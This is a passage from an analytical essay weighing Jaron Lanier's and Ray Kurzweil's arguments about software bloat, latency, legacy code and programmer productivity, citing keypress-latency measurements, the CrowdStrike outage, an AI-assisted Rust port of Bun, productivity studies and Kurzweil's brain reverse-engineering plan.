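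On these figures, reading the whole disk in one continuous pass took 50 seconds in 1983 and about 14 minutes in 2003. Reading it in scattered 4,000-byte pieces would have taken about six minutes on the old disk and more than a day on the new one.

The gap was smaller in Lanier's decade. Between Patterson's disks of 1990 and 1998, capacity and transfer rate both grew about sixfold, while the delay before each read roughly halved. If a program's data had grown as fast as disk capacity, reading it in one pass would have taken about as long as before, but jumping around the disk would have taken about three times as long. These were disks for large computers, and laptop disks seem to have grown faster. Lanier's explanation is therefore plausible for a program that opens thousands of small files.

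Lanier compared such bottlenecks to traffic in Manhattan, where he said trips were faster in the days of horses. But a slow computer part is easier to replace than a street. Solid-state drives, which have no moving parts, later cut the delay from several milliseconds to around a tenth of a millisecond. Engineers can fix such imbalances, but usually only after they have slowed the rest of the machine for years.

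### The reverse Moore's law

Lanier combined these complaints in what he called a reverse Moore's law. As processors get faster and memory gets cheaper, he wrote, software becomes slower and more bloated until it uses up all the available processing power and memory.

The idea dates back to at least February 1995, when the Swiss computer scientist Niklaus Wirth quoted two humorous laws in *A Plea for Lean Software*. The first, which he credited to Parkinson, holds that software expands to fill the available memory. The second, credited to Reiser, holds that software gets slower more rapidly than hardware gets faster. Programmers now usually call the second Wirth's law.

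Wirth said that an interactive text editor had needed about 8,000 bytes of storage 25 years earlier, and that modern ones used 100 times as much to do essentially the same job. Over the 15 years to 1993, the power of Intel's main family of processors grew 335-fold. He thought vendors used this growth to add almost any feature customers wanted, and that customers could not tell essential features from those that were just nice to have. Like Lanier, he also blamed haste, which he thought was probably the main reason for bulky software.

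Wirth backed up his argument by writing a complete system, Oberon, with Jürg Gutknecht in three years. Its core, including an editor and a compiler, took up less than 200 kilobytes, which shows that much of the bulk was avoidable. But the basic system displayed only text, and most buyers in 1995 wanted the features Wirth had left out.

In his reply on Edge, Kurzweil similarly argued that where software responded slowly, the main reason was that users kept asking for more functions. If they were willing to freeze the functions, he said, faster hardware would soon eliminate the delays. He denied that old software was better in any way. He said Lanier had forgotten how unresponsive and limited the old machines were, and invited him to try doing a day's work to modern standards on a 15-year-old computer. He compared nostalgia for old software to an idyllic view of life hundreds of years ago,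 when people had no machines to get frustrated with but lived less than half as long.

Kurzweil is right that the old machines did less. But Lanier had claimed specifically that computers tended to take longer to respond to a keypress in 2000 than they had 15 years earlier. Kurzweil rejected this, but neither man gave measurements. Kurzweil's explanation also implies that extra functions cause most of the delay, and researchers can check both this and Lanier's claim.

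### Measured delays between keypress and screen

The engineer Dan Luu suspected that his computers were slower than the ones he had used as a child but did not trust the feeling. In 2017 he filmed people's machines with a high-speed camera and timed how long it took from when a key began to move until the screen finished showing the character.

In Luu's results, which The Mac Observer reprinted, an Apple IIe from 1983 took 30 milliseconds to respond and a Windows PC from 2017 took 200, although the PC's processor ran at 4,200 times the clock speed. Those delays equal 30,000 clock cycles on the Apple and 840 million on the PC, though most of a modern delay is waiting. Andy Matuschak, who used to work on the iPhone's software, told Luu that the computing itself usually takes a few milliseconds. The rest is spent passing the event between programs and waiting for the next input scan or screen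 redraw.

The contrast between these two machines exaggerates the decline. The 2017 PC had built-in graphics that redrew Luu's screen only 30 times a second. On the same PC running Linux, a cheap graphics card that redrew the screen 60 times a second cut the delay from 170 milliseconds to 90. Some old machines were slow too. A NeXT Cube from 1988 took 150 milliseconds, and a Symbolics 3620 from 1986 took 300, the longest in the table. Luu wrote in *Keyboard latency* that computers from the 1970s and 1980s commonly took 30 to 50 milliseconds and modern ones often 100 to 200, but the earlier range fits cheap home computers better than expensive workstations.

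Lanier's best support in the table comes from a 2002 iMac, close to the time of his essay. The same machine took 70 milliseconds with Mac OS 9 and 120 with its successor, OS X, so the newer software caused the slowdown. OS X also kept programs out of one another's memory, so a faulty program was much less likely to crash the whole computer.

Later tests mostly found shorter delays:

- Stapelberg (2018) measured less than half a millisecond of processing for Linux and the text editor Emacs combined. He concluded that the monitor's refresh rate was by far the biggest factor in the total delay.
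- Schmid, Bierschneider and colleagues (2023), in *Effects of Text Input Latency on Performance and Task Load*, measured 20 milliseconds on a gaming PC whose screen refreshed 240 times a second.
- Late Mate's *Update 003* (2024) gives an average of 43 milliseconds for one terminal program, a window for typing text commands.
- Austin (2024), in *Terminal Latency on Windows*, found 33 to 67 milliseconds for terminals in a small window and 46 to 88 for full-screen ones.

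Luu's method would have given higher figures, because it included the key's travel time and ran until the screen finished changing. Even so, a well-chosen modern computer can roughly match the Apple IIe. These results support Lanier's weaker point that an enormous gain in processor speed need not reach the user, but they do not fit a law under which software keeps getting slower.

Austin's tests also cast doubt on Kurzweil's explanation that programs gained functions in exchange for a little delay. The oldest Windows console had the shortest delay, but it could not show emoji or italics and took 21.8 seconds to print a file of 100,000 lines. Microsoft's newer Windows Terminal had a longer delay but printed the file in 5.3 seconds. A third program, MinTTY, displayed italics and basic emoji, printed the file in 0.6 seconds, and matched the old console's delay in one small-window test, so the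 functions did not require the longer delay. Microsoft later released a version of Windows Terminal that, by Austin's account, cut its delay by half.

The same thing happened on Linux. *Just How Much Faster Are the GNOME 46 Terminals?* (2024) compares several terminals before and after an update that brought them from well behind the fastest to almost level with it. The old version was probably slower mainly because it redrew the window on a timer, 40 times a second, which can add up to 25 milliseconds of delay. The new version redraws with each refresh of the monitor. The surrounding system also affects the delay. In tests by the Linux news site LWN, delays were at least twice as long, and in some cases ten times as long, on one version of Linux with a full graphical desktop as on a plain installation of another version.

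Luu noticed that published tests of terminals had measured only how fast they could print large amounts of text. After he measured their response delay, some programmers reduced it. Much of the slowness seems to have come from neglect, a human failing of the kind Lanier listed but easier to correct than he suggested.

The delay hardly slows most typing. Schmid and colleagues asked 31 people to copy and correct texts with delays of 20 and 200 milliseconds. The longer delay did not significantly slow the copying, although people found it more frustrating, but it did slow them when they had to move around a text and delete errors.

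### Legacy code and lock-in

Lanier's claim about legacy code matters more to his argument than slow typing does, because it concerns whether programmers can keep improving software at all. In his 2006 essay, he explained how brittleness leads to lock-in, the state in which so much depends on an early choice that changing it is no longer practical. Once newer programs rely on an older one, changing the older one may break them, so people leave it alone.

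Lanier's example was the computer file. Ted Nelson, who invented the idea of linked digital content, and Jef Raskin, who started the Macintosh project at Apple, both wanted one large field of data instead of files. UNIX, Windows and the finished Macintosh all used files, and Lanier thought physicists would give up the photon before computer scientists gave up the file. Phones now hide files from users much of the time, but their software still relies on them.

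Kurzweil asked why, if complex support systems necessarily caused lock-in, it had not stopped the internet from expanding. The internet did grow by many orders of magnitude, but lock-in made one of its basic parts very slow to replace. Engineers published a new internet addressing system, IPv6, in 1998 because the old one would run out of addresses. More than 25 years later, only about half of Google's users reach Google over IPv6.

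Meir Lehman began studying the growth of IBM's operating system OS/360 around 1970, long before this exchange, and he and Laszlo Belady later formulated laws of software evolution. One is that a program in real-world use must keep changing or it becomes less and less satisfactory. Another is that a changing program becomes more complex unless someone works to prevent it. The second law resembles Lanier's claim, but it implies that people can control complexity if they devote resources to it.

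Władysław Turski, a colleague of Lehman's, quantified the burden in 1996. In his model, each release adds an amount of code inversely proportional to the square of the program's existing size. With the same effort, a program ten times as large grows a hundredth as much per release. A program's size therefore rises as the cube root of the number of releases, so doubling the size takes about eight times as many releases.

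The Linux kernel did not follow this pattern. It grew from about 176,000 lines at version 1.0 in 1994 to more than 40 million in early 2025, doubling about every four years on average. In 2000 Michael Godfrey and Qiang Tu reported that it was growing faster than linearly, although Lehman's work had led them to expect a slowdown. That same year, Lanier singled out Linux as a return to "embarrassingly primitive" technology.

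Lines of code don't measure progress, and much of Linux's growth was easy to add. Godfrey and Tu found that more than half of the kernel consisted of drivers, which are written for particular devices and barely depend on one another. In a 2010 study of 810 versions, Ayelet Israeli and Dror Feitelson found that the average function had become simpler, though mainly because programmers had added many small ones. Growth also took more people, and roughly 2,000 developers now contribute to each release. Linux shows that a very large program can remain changeable if its parts are fairly independent and many people maintain it, but not that the work takes little effort.

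Linux also shows where lock-in remains. Its creator, Linus Torvalds, insists that changes to the kernel must not break existing programs. Developers can rewrite the kernel's internals freely, but they have to preserve the interface that other software relies on. Lanier was right that this interface would last, but too pessimistic about what people could build on it. In 2006 he wrote that virtual reality was "only barely possible" on systems like UNIX or Linux, yet Meta has since sold millions of headsets that run on a Linux kernel.

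Lanier also described a future in which hardware kept improving and software stayed mediocre. He wrote that after another 20 or 30 years of Moore's law, maintaining the world's computers would occupy almost every living person, producing "a planet of helpdesks". He made the prediction half in jest, and it has not come close to happening. The world has some tens of millions of software developers, and most people's jobs involve using software rather than repairing it.

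### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running its Falcon software. Microsoft estimated that 8.5 million Windows machines crashed. Airlines cancelled flights and hospitals postponed treatment. CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes, but many machines crashed again each time they started, so staff had to repair them by hand.

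CrowdStrike traced the failure to a mismatch between two of its own components. One defined a type of threat data with 21 fields, but the code that used the definition supplied only 20 values. Nobody noticed because earlier updates did not check the last field. The July update did, so the program tried to read a value that was not there. CrowdStrike's checking program had passed the update because it was also written on the assumption that there would be 21 values.

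The outage closely fits Lanier's description of subtle incompatibilities between chunks of software created at different times. It is weaker evidence about legacy code, since CrowdStrike had introduced the 21-field definition only that February. The mistake also did not require a huge program. The damage was great because millions of machines ran identical software with access to the core of Windows, and CrowdStrike sent the update to all of them at once. The company has since released such updates in stages, which limits the damage but does not make the code less brittle.

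Security companies' access to the core of Windows was an older design choice. A Microsoft spokesman partly blamed a 2009 agreement with the European Commission that gives those companies the same access as Microsoft's own products. In 2025, after a worldwide failure made the change urgent, Microsoft began testing a way for their products to work outside the core.

### The Bun port

Strong evidence against Lanier's view of legacy code appeared in July 2026. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Jarred Sumner, 2026) described how AI agents had translated Bun, a widely used set of tools for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig into Rust. Sumner was worried about crashes, and Willison (2026) quotes his complaint that Bun mixed automatic and manual memory management. Rust's compiler rejects many of the mistakes that this mixture causes.

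Bun had 535,496 lines of Zig. Sumner estimated that a small team would need a year to rewrite it, and would have to stop fixing bugs and adding features in the meantime. *The Rustification of Bun* reports that the agents took 11 days and cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices.

According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?*, Sumner ran 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude in parallel, and two hostile reviews checked each change. The agents translated the whole program in about two days. None of it compiled at first, and fixing some 1,600 compiler errors took about 12 more hours. *Anthropic RUSTed the BUN* puts the finished work at just over a million lines of Rust. That is nearly twice the size of the original, though the two counts may treat comments differently.

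The programmer Mitchell Hashimoto concluded, in a comment that Willison reposted, that programming languages "used to be LOCK IN" and increasingly are not. He thought Bun could now move to almost any language in a week or two. Lanier's argument rests partly on the difficulty of replacing old code. If Hashimoto is right, this has become much easier, and teams can replace code that they once could only patch.

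Generalising from this result requires care. Anthropic owns Bun and employs Sumner, who used a pre-release version of its Claude Fable 5, so the company had an interest in a good result. The conditions were also unusually favourable, because Bun already had a large set of tests that did not depend on the program's language and that the agents could run to check that the translation behaved like the original. Many old bank and government systems have poor tests, and nobody fully knows what those systems are supposed to do.

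Sumner also chose to keep the program's behaviour as close as possible to the original, so the port removed lock-in to a language but not to a design or an interface. Bun still has to run programs written for Node.js, an older tool with the same purpose, which means copying some of its oddities. By 19 July Willison had found the Rust version running inside Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, on what he took to be millions of devices, though it had not yet reached an ordinary release of Bun. The translation evidently works, but it is too early to know whether people can maintain a million lines of code that none of them wrote.

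### Which causes affect AI

Rising computing requirements are relevant to whether anyone can build human-level AI, but delays between keypress and screen in office software and terminals have almost no bearing on it. Most current language models use a design called the transformer, which in its basic form compares every piece of a text with every other. For these comparisons the exponent *k* is 2, so a text twice as long takes four times the computing.

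The computing needed for training also rises steeply. In 2022 Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind found that developers use computing power best when they increase a model's size and training data in equal proportion. Training compute is roughly proportional to size multiplied by data, so doubling both quadruples it. Lanier's mathematics applies here, but developers pay for the extra computing because the larger model can do more, whereas his indexing program did the same job more slowly.

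Uneven progress in hardware also affects AI. In *AI and Memory Wall* (2024), Amir Gholami and colleagues reported that the peak speed of server processors had grown about 60,000-fold in 20 years, while the rate at which memory supplies data had grown only about 100-fold and the speed of links between chips about 30-fold. Expensive AI chips therefore spend part of their time waiting for data, and programmers have had to redesign basic operations to move less of it. A chart of processor speed alone overstates what a developer can get from the hardware.

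Legacy code and hurried shortcuts mostly affect the software around a machine-learning model. D. Sculley and colleagues at Google estimated in 2015 that as little as 5 per cent of the code in a mature machine-learning system might do any learning, with the rest connecting it to other software. The trained network does not accumulate old instructions as an operating system does, and a developer with enough money can train a new one from scratch. But an AI agent that books a flight still has to work with the airline's old reservation system, so legacy code can limit what the agent gets done even if it does not limit how intelligent the agent is.

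## Kurzweil's claim that software was improving exponentially too

Software as a whole can improve even when some code is old and some programs are slow. Kurzweil held that it was improving exponentially, citing the price of speech recognition and his own experience running programming teams.

### Speech recognition from 1985 to 2001

Kurzweil wrote that in 1985 a $5,000 speech recognition program had a vocabulary of 1,000 words, could not handle continuous speech, took three hours to train and was not very accurate. By 2001, a $50 program had a vocabulary of 100,000 words, handled continuous speech, took five minutes to train and was far more accurate.

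The price fell 100-fold while the vocabulary grew 100-fold, so a dollar bought 10,000 times as many words. That is 13.3 doublings in 16 years, or one every 1.2 years. The calculation leaves out the gains in accuracy and training time, so it understates the improvement.

Buyers got much more for their money, but the figures do not show how much of the gain came from better software. At Kurzweil's own rate of one doubling a year, the computing power a dollar could buy rose about 65,000-fold (2^16) over the same period, more than the rise in words per dollar. Speech recognition needs a lot of computing because the program has to compare each stretch of sound with many possible words. In an excerpt from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, Kurzweil (1999) wrote that personal computers had only just become fast enough for continuous speech, "courtesy of Moore's Law". The software price also excludes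 the price of the computer. In *Enter the Dragon*, Garfinkel described a rival program that cost $99.95 in 1998 and ran on a new PC costing just under $2,000.

Larger sales can also cut the price. A company that spends $5 million writing a program can recover the money from 1,000 customers paying $5,000 each or from 100,000 paying $50. If faster PCs bring in 100 times as many buyers, the price can fall 100-fold without any improvement in programming.

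Vocabulary size is also an awkward measure. A few thousand common words make up most ordinary speech, so the first 10,000 words are worth far more to a user than the next 90,000. The starting date matters too. According to Myers (2021), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University had reached a 1,000-word vocabulary by 1976, nine years before Kurzweil's comparison begins. On the other hand, a word count doesn't show how little the early products could do. Time's *Can we talk?* (1986) called the 1,000-word vocabulary of a machine from Kurzweil's own company a breakthrough, but noted that the machine had few practical uses.

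Running the 1985 program on a 2001 computer, or the 2001 program on a 1985 computer, would more cleanly separate the improvement due to software from the improvement due to hardware. Kurzweil reported no such test.

### The six-year doubling time

Kurzweil's second piece of evidence was that programmers had become more productive. His teams of three or four people did in a few months what would have taken a dozen or more people a year or more to do 25 years earlier. He credited better tools, libraries of ready-made code and other support systems, and estimated that software productivity doubled about every six years.

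The anecdote and the estimate roughly agree. Doubling every six years gives an 18-fold gain over 25 years (2^(25/6)). A dozen people working for a year put in 144 person-months. Three people working for three months put in nine, a 16-fold gain, and four people working for four months put in 16, a ninefold gain. These gains imply doubling times of 6.3 and 7.9 years, though Kurzweil said "or more", so the doubling time could be shorter.

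This agreement is only weak support, because Kurzweil may well have based the estimate on the same memories. Two data points cannot show that growth was exponential, since a straight line fits them equally well. Kurzweil also relied on his own judgment that the two teams' achievements were comparable. In 1976 his company was launching its reading machine, so its programmers may have had to invent methods that a team in 2001 could look up.

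Kurzweil's two pieces of evidence also imply very different rates of improvement. If programmers became only 6.3 times as productive between 1985 and 2001 (2^(16/6)), something else must account for the remaining factor of about 1,600 in words per dollar. Some of it probably came from better recognition methods, which a measure of programmers' output may not capture, but faster chips and larger sales could account for most of the rest.

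Kurzweil's own estimate supports Lanier's second premise, that the craft of writing software does not improve at anything like the rate of hardware. Over 30 years, Kurzweil's rate for hardware gives about a billion-fold gain, whereas doubling every six years multiplies software productivity by only 32 (2^5). The two men disagreed about whether the slower improvement was still worth calling exponential. Kurzweil's rate for software is about 12 per cent a year, which would be strong growth for most industries over 30 years.

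### Whether the forecast needs productivity to keep up

Doubling programmers' speed every six years does little to answer Lanier's fourth premise, that nobody had shown they could write the software for human-level AI at all. It might be enough if that software were a known job of fixed size. Programmers would work 32 times as fast in 2031 as in 2001, so a program that would have taken a million person-years to write would take about 31,000.

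Kurzweil based his forecast on his plan to reverse-engineer the brain rather than on productivity, and he called the plan his most important point immediately after giving the estimate. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* quotes a passage from his 2005 book in which he called the organisation and content of the computing resources "even more critical" than their capacity.

Kurzweil's plan also used self-organising methods, whose behaviour comes largely from data, so the hand-written part of a program need not grow as fast as the hardware. Productivity would still affect the cost and the date, because someone would have to turn models of several hundred brain regions into working software. But whether the plan could work does not depend on whether productivity doubles every six years, as he estimated, or every 12. The estimate is mainly an answer to Lanier's complaint that software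 hardly improves.

### Measurements of productivity since the 1970s

Researchers measure productivity by dividing output by input. Hours of work are a reasonable measure of input, but software has no agreed unit of output. *A Systematic Review of Productivity Factors in Software Development* (2018) describes two early attempts to measure productivity. In 1977 Walston and Felix measured the effort per line of code. Albrecht then proposed function points, which count what a program does for its users, such as accepting inputs, producing reports and storing files, with more points for complex functions.

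Counting lines of code makes a programmer who does a job in 50 lines look a tenth as productive as one who needs 500. Function points avoid this problem, but they mostly don't measure how hard it is to turn the input into the output. They therefore suit payroll systems much better than AI. A speech recogniser, for example, takes in sound and produces text, so it would earn few points however well it worked.

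Premraj, Kitchenham and colleagues, in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Productivity Over Time*, used a variant of function points to study 602 projects by Finnish companies from 1978 to 2003. Average output was 0.177 points per hour in an earlier study of projects from 1978 to 1994 and 0.233 in projects from 1997 to 2003, a gain of about a third. The two groups are roughly ten to 14 years apart, depending on how one allows for the scarcity of early projects. At Kurzweil's rate, productivity would have more than tripled in ten years, but the Finnish averages imply a doubling time of at least 25 years.

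After adjusting for project size, type and business sector, the researchers found that productivity improved until the early 1990s, worsened until about 1997, then improved gently and leveled off. Companies had submitted their own projects in return for a discount on access to the data, so the sample was not random. Banking and insurance projects, the least productive kinds, made up a growing share of it, which may have hidden some progress in the raw averages. Individual projects also differed far more than the averages did. Even after the researchers removed extreme cases, the best project produced 27 times as many points per hour as the worst.

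A larger dataset shows an even less favourable trend. TechWell's *Long-Term Trends* (2015) reported that QSM, a company that sells software for estimating projects, had found decreases in project size, effort and productivity over time. QSM's *Long Term Trends in Software Development* covers more than 10,000 business projects completed since 1980. Average effort per project has fallen by nearly half since the 1980s, but the average number of new or modified function points has fallen by 59 per cent. Dividing average function points by average effort suggests that output per hour fell by about a fifth.

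This does not show that programmers got worse, because the shift to smaller projects lowers the average by itself. In QSM's data, larger projects are more productive by every measure. More importantly, QSM counts only new and modified work, so a programmer who adds maps or card payments to a website by plugging in existing code gets little credit for the finished feature. Kurzweil compared what teams achieved, including what they got from libraries, and reuse was one of his main reasons for expecting productivity to rise, so the measurements leave out part of the gain he had in mind. Still, neither set of data comes close to his 12 per cent a year, and he offered no measurements of his own that did.

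The Finnish data also bear on Lanier's claim that software gets harder to manage as it grows. If he was right, doubling a project's size should more than double the effort. Premraj and colleagues found that effort rose with size to the power of 0.96, so doubling the size multiplied the effort by 1.95. They could not statistically distinguish this from exact doubling. They cite an older estimate of 1.20 for software embedded in other equipment, which would multiply the effort by 2.3. The result is evidence against Lanier's claim only for completed and reported business software projects of up to about 5,000 function points. QSM's *Analysis Function Point Trends* warns that records of failed projects are incomplete if they exist at all, so the data could miss the large failures Lanier would expect.

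### Speech recognition after 2001

In 2010 Robert Fortner claimed that the accuracy of speech recognition had stopped improving in 2001, before reaching human levels. A post on the economics website Econlib (2010) quoted him, criticised Kurzweil's optimism and concluded that raw computing power was not enough to solve complex problems. One reader, Mark Bahner, objected that Fortner had chosen a curve that ended in 2002, and that another curve on the original chart, for conversational speech, continued to 2004 and showed improvement. Another reader said that programs trained on one person's voice worked very well. The evidence for a complete stall was thin, although accuracy on ordinary conversation was still well short of human levels.

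Most recognisers of that period used hidden Markov models, which treat speech as a chain of sounds and calculate how likely each sound is to follow the last. In 2011 Frank Seide and colleagues at Microsoft combined such a model with a deep neural network, which has many layers of simple units that learn from examples. On a standard test using recorded telephone conversations, the word error rate fell from 27.4 to 18.5 per cent. By 2016 another Microsoft team had reduced it to 5.9 per cent, about the same as professional transcribers on that test, but background noise and unfamiliar accents continued to cause trouble.

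In 2022 OpenAI released Whisper, a speech recognition model that handles dozens of languages and that anyone can download for free. Kurzweil's measure of words per dollar can't be meaningfully applied to software with a price of zero.

The improvement since 2001 strongly supports Kurzweil's belief that speech recognition would keep getting better, but it did not follow a steady exponential. Progress was slow for several years, then rapid once researchers changed their methods. Kurzweil had listed neural networks among his self-organising methods in 2001, so he can claim some credit for foreseeing the change, though his list also included Markov models. In 2012 Geoffrey Hinton and colleagues credited both better learning algorithms and faster computers with making deep networks practical. No one in 2001 could have predicted from computing power alone when the gains would come.

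### The 2005 book and the advisory report

Kurzweil expanded his argument in "The Criticism from Software", part of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). According to the summary quoted in *Responses to contrarianism in AI*, he cited gains in productivity, software complexity and algorithmic efficiency, and noted that search engines and games routinely used AI techniques that had been research projects a decade earlier. In *Kurzweil responds* (2011), his reply to criticism by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, he cited *Designing a Digital Future* (2010), a report by PCAST, a council of advisers to the US president. The report's main example, quoted in *Does progress in algorithms beat progress in hardware* (2012), came from the mathematician Martin Grötschel. A production-planning problem that would have taken 82 years to solve in 1988 took about a minute in 2003, with a factor of roughly 1,000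 from faster processors and 43,000 from better algorithms. Unlike the speech recognition example, this one separates software gains from hardware gains, but it concerns one kind of numerical problem and measures how fast programs run rather than how fast people write them. Kurzweil also left out the report's caveat that progress in areas such as speech recognition and translation is "difficult to quantify", which is reproduced in StorageMojo's *Will algorithms leap Moore's wall* (2011).

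### AI-assisted programming in 2026

By 2026 many programmers were using AI tools that could write most of their code. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a software company whose chief technology officer had asked engineers in June 2025 to double their output of merged pull requests within a year. A pull request is a set of changes that a programmer proposes and colleagues normally review before adding it to a program. The study used records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

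The average number of pull requests per active developer rose 2.09 times, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. To estimate how much of this came from AI, the researchers compared each developer's output before and after adopting the tools and allowed for changes that affected everyone in the same month. Their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. Two other statistical methods gave gains of about 14 and 18 per cent, and the 18 per cent result was not statistically significant. The researchers think these methods attribute too much of the rise in early 2026 to changes that affected everyone. Developers also chose when to adopt AI and how heavily to use it, so the size of the effect remains uncertain.

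The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, so developers do not seem to have met the target simply by splitting their work into smaller pieces. But some of the burden moved to reviewers, who each handled about twice as many pull requests as before. The share that received any human review fell from 89 to 68 per cent, while the share that received an automated review rose from about 19 to 84 per cent. The proportion of changes that developers later reversed did not rise, which is mildly reassuring, although it is weak evidence of how easy the code will be to maintain.

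Adopting AI raised output by 44 per cent in code collections created since 2022, but by only 12 per cent in older ones, a gain too small to distinguish from chance. This fits Lanier's view that legacy code holds programmers back, though the newer collections also used more modern technology. The Bun port showed that AI can transform an old program quickly when good tests can check the result, but there was no sign of a comparable gain in the company's older code.

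In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) measured how coding tools affect both the writing and the release of software. They matched each of more than 100,000 developers on the code-sharing site GitHub with a similar developer from a year earlier. Tools that complete a line as the programmer types raised the number of commits, or saved sets of changes, by about 40 per cent. Adding agents that work alongside the programmer brought the gain to about 140 per cent, and adding agents that work on their own brought it to 180 per cent. But the number of projects that developers worked on rose by only 50 per cent, and the number of releases by 30 per cent.

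Demirer and colleagues attribute the difference to work that people still have to do, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI output and human effort. This number measures how easily one input can replace another, and at zero it cannot replace it at all. As a simplified example, suppose that finished software depends equally on code *C* and human effort *H*. With an elasticity of 0.25, output is

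(½*C*^(−3) + ½*H*^(−3))^(−1/3)

If code and human work both start at 1 and the amount of code doubles, output rises by 21 per cent. Even an unlimited supply of code would raise output by only 26 per cent, unless people also did more work or AI took over some of it.

Users had not obviously benefited by the time of the study. More new apps appeared on Apple's App Store, the Chrome Web Store and, to a lesser extent, Google Play, but total use of new apps in their first three months did not rise on any of the four marketplaces that Demirer and colleagues examined. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need more time to find them. The data also exclude software that companies write for their own use, where some of the gains may be.

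Kurzweil's six-year doubling time would require a gain of about 59 per cent from 2022 to 2026 (2^(4/6)). AI's effect on commits is about three times that, its effect on the number of projects is close to it, and its effect on releases is only about half. Other things can also make programmers more productive, so one cannot tell from these figures whether his rate was right for the period. The answer depends heavily on whether one counts code or finished software, and Kurzweil's anecdote was about finished work.

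## Reverse-engineering the brain as a source of AI software

Kurzweil called reverse-engineering the brain his primary thesis about the software of intelligence. He complained that Lanier had left it out and portrayed the forecasters as waiting for the software to appear in some unspecified way.

### The plan and its date

Kurzweil's plan had five steps:

1. Scan the brain at ever higher resolution, until the scans show individual neurons and their connections.
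2. Build a mathematical model of each of the hundreds of types of neuron.
3. Work out how each brain region transforms the information that reaches it.
4. Where possible, replace the detailed simulation of a region's neurons with a simpler algorithm that gives the same results.
5. Combine the models of several hundred regions with one another and with other AI methods.

The fourth step distinguishes the plan from whole-brain emulation, which copies a brain in enough detail to reproduce its inner workings. The inner ear, for example, separates sounds by frequency using a fluid-filled coil and thousands of hair cells. A program that needs only the result can use digital filters instead. Kurzweil said that such replacements often need much less computation than a neuron-by-neuron model.

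In July 2001 Kurzweil called it "a conservative scenario" that detailed models of all the brain's regions would exist within thirty years. He supported this by claiming that the speed, cost-effectiveness and bandwidth of human brain scanning were doubling every year.

That trend covers only scanning, the first step. Scanning, like transcribing a genome, can be measured in obvious units, but nobody has a unit for how well they understand a brain region. Kurzweil said that knowledge of neurons was also growing rapidly and that researchers were recreating ever larger clusters of them, but he gave no figures for either claim.

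Kurzweil defended the long time frame in a letter to *Scientific American*, which his website reprinted as *Planning A Head* (Kurzweil, 2003). He wrote that a generation of technology lasted five to eight years and that the pace of change was doubling about every decade. He therefore expected a dozen generations of brain-research technology in the next thirty years, rather than the four to six that a constant pace would give. The arithmetic works if a generation initially lasts eight years, but the doubling came from his own models.

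### Lloyd Watts's model of hearing

Kurzweil's main evidence that the plan could work was the engineer Lloyd Watts's model of the auditory system. According to MIT Technology Review's *Clear Calls* (2008), Watts went to Caltech in 1989 to study hearing with the chip designer Carver Mead, and later continued at Interval Research, a laboratory owned by the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen. Kurzweil reported that Watts had modelled more than a dozen brain regions in software and that the model matched the results of subtle experiments on human hearing. As the first stage of a speech recogniser, it could pick out one speaker against background sounds.

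*Commercializing Auditory Neuroscience* (Watts 2007) gave a more modest account. Between 1998 and 2002, Watts built working models of parts of the auditory pathway and checked them with the neuroscientists who had done the original research. His early demonstrations showed the output of the cochlea, compared the timing and loudness of sounds at the two ears, and detected several pitches at once. These are mostly early stages of hearing. He thought a large team might finish a realistic model of the whole pathway between 2015 and 2020, after a decade of work.

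Watts founded the company Audience in 2000. It spent two years on recognising speech in noisy places, then decided it could make more money by cleaning up mobile phone calls. Its system split the sound from the phone's microphones into fine frequency bands and labelled the sound in each by features such as pitch, direction and time of onset. It then grouped the parts that seemed to come from the same source, kept the caller's voice, and turned the result back into audio.

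Watts told MIT Technology Review that the technology "literally replicates the human hearing system", but he had earlier listed several differences. The brain computes with electrical spikes and does not turn its results back into sound, while Audience's product used ordinary digital numbers and had to produce audio. Kurzweil's fourth step allows for such differences, since it lets engineers change the mechanism as long as they preserve the function.

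The first phone with Audience's chip went on sale in Japan in 2008. The company claimed to reduce noise by 25 decibels, against 6 to 12 for conventional methods, or to cut noise power by a factor of about 300 rather than 4 to 16. Apple then put the chip in the iPhone 4. Audience's sales rose from $6 million in 2009 to $98 million in 2011, according to Renaissance Capital's *iPhone technology supplier Audience sets terms for $79 million US IPO* (2012). Audience went public in May 2012. That September it announced that Apple was unlikely to use its technology in the next iPhone, and its shares fell by more than 60 per cent, as Damouni (2012) reported in *Audience Inc shows Apple’s coattails no easy ride*. In 2015 the microphone maker Knowles agreed to buy the company for about $85 million, not counting its cash (Knowles, 2015). By then, more than 500 million devices contained Audience's products.

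Audience shows that studying a brain pathway can produce useful software, at least for the early processing of sound. But when Knowles bought the company in 2015, the first year of the period in which Watts had hoped for a full model of hearing, it made sound-processing products for phones. Customers would pay for software that modeled one part of the auditory system, so the company had little reason to model the rest. Workshop slides by Watts (2008) list Kurzweil among the company's investors and advisers, so he was not a disinterested observer of the later work.

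### Allen's complexity brake

Allen also knew the work firsthand. He owned Interval, advised Watts in 1998 to concentrate on algorithms and stay flexible about hardware, and founded the Allen Institute for Brain Science, which maps brains, in 2003. In October 2011, he and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued against Kurzweil's timetable in MIT Technology Review.

Allen and Greaves's argument in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) starts from the premise that human-level AI needs software as well as hardware, according to the summary in AI Impacts' *Allen, The Singularity Isn't Near*. That software could come from a detailed scientific understanding of the brain, from a way to duplicate brains, or from building something equivalent from scratch. Allen and Greaves thought Kurzweil's dates required a massive acceleration in understanding the brain. They saw no sign of one, because scientific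 breakthroughs come irregularly and sometimes force researchers to reconsider what they thought was settled.

Allen and Greaves also gave a reason to expect progress to slow, which they called the "complexity brake". As scientists study a natural system more closely, they need more specialised knowledge and more complicated theories. In a passage quoted in The Dish's *The Pace Of Progress* (2011), they wrote that understanding the brain's neural structure "is getting harder as we learn more". They thought every part of the brain had evolved to do a particular job, so a scientist who understands one part cannot simply apply the same explanation to the next, as an engineer can with a computer's identical transistors.

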